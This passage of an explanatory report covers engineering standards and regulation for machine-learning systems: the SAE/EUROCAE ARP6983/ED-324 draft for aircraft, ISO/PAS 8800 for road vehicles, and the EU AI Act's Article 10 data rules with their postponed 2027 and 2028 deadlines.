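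Companies also need an accepted engineering method for meeting such rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop one. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* examines why engineers cannot rely on existing standards when working with AI. DO-178C, for example, calls for a complete specification, which a neural network usually lacks.

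The committee has responded by drafting a standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August 2025, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a list of the committee's work, includes a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of June 2027. The first edition may therefore not fully cover controllers trained by trial and error.

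In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. This voluntary specification supplements the automotive industry's standards on faults in electronic systems and on hazards that arise without any fault. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data sets through a defined process, support their safety claim with evidence from analysis and testing, and continue to watch for problems once the vehicles are on the road. It does not prescribe one verification method for every network.

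The EU's AI Act has legal force across many industries. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and account for the particular setting where the system will work. If a controller is supposed to handle valve faults, a log with only two minutes of them would be hard to defend under these rules.

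Article 10 concerns the data and does not require a proof about the trained network. Other articles of the Act require suitable levels of accuracy and robustness, and testing against measures and probability thresholds that the developer sets in advance. A developer could meet such a threshold with statistical evidence, which does not rule out rare failures.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set dates in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), that law took effect on 27 July 2026, and the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the uses that the Act lists individually, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already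 fall under certain EU safety laws.

Aircraft and cars have their own EU safety laws, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the authorities must take the Act's requirements into account when they write detailed rules for those vehicles. This is partly why EASA drafted NPA 2025-07.
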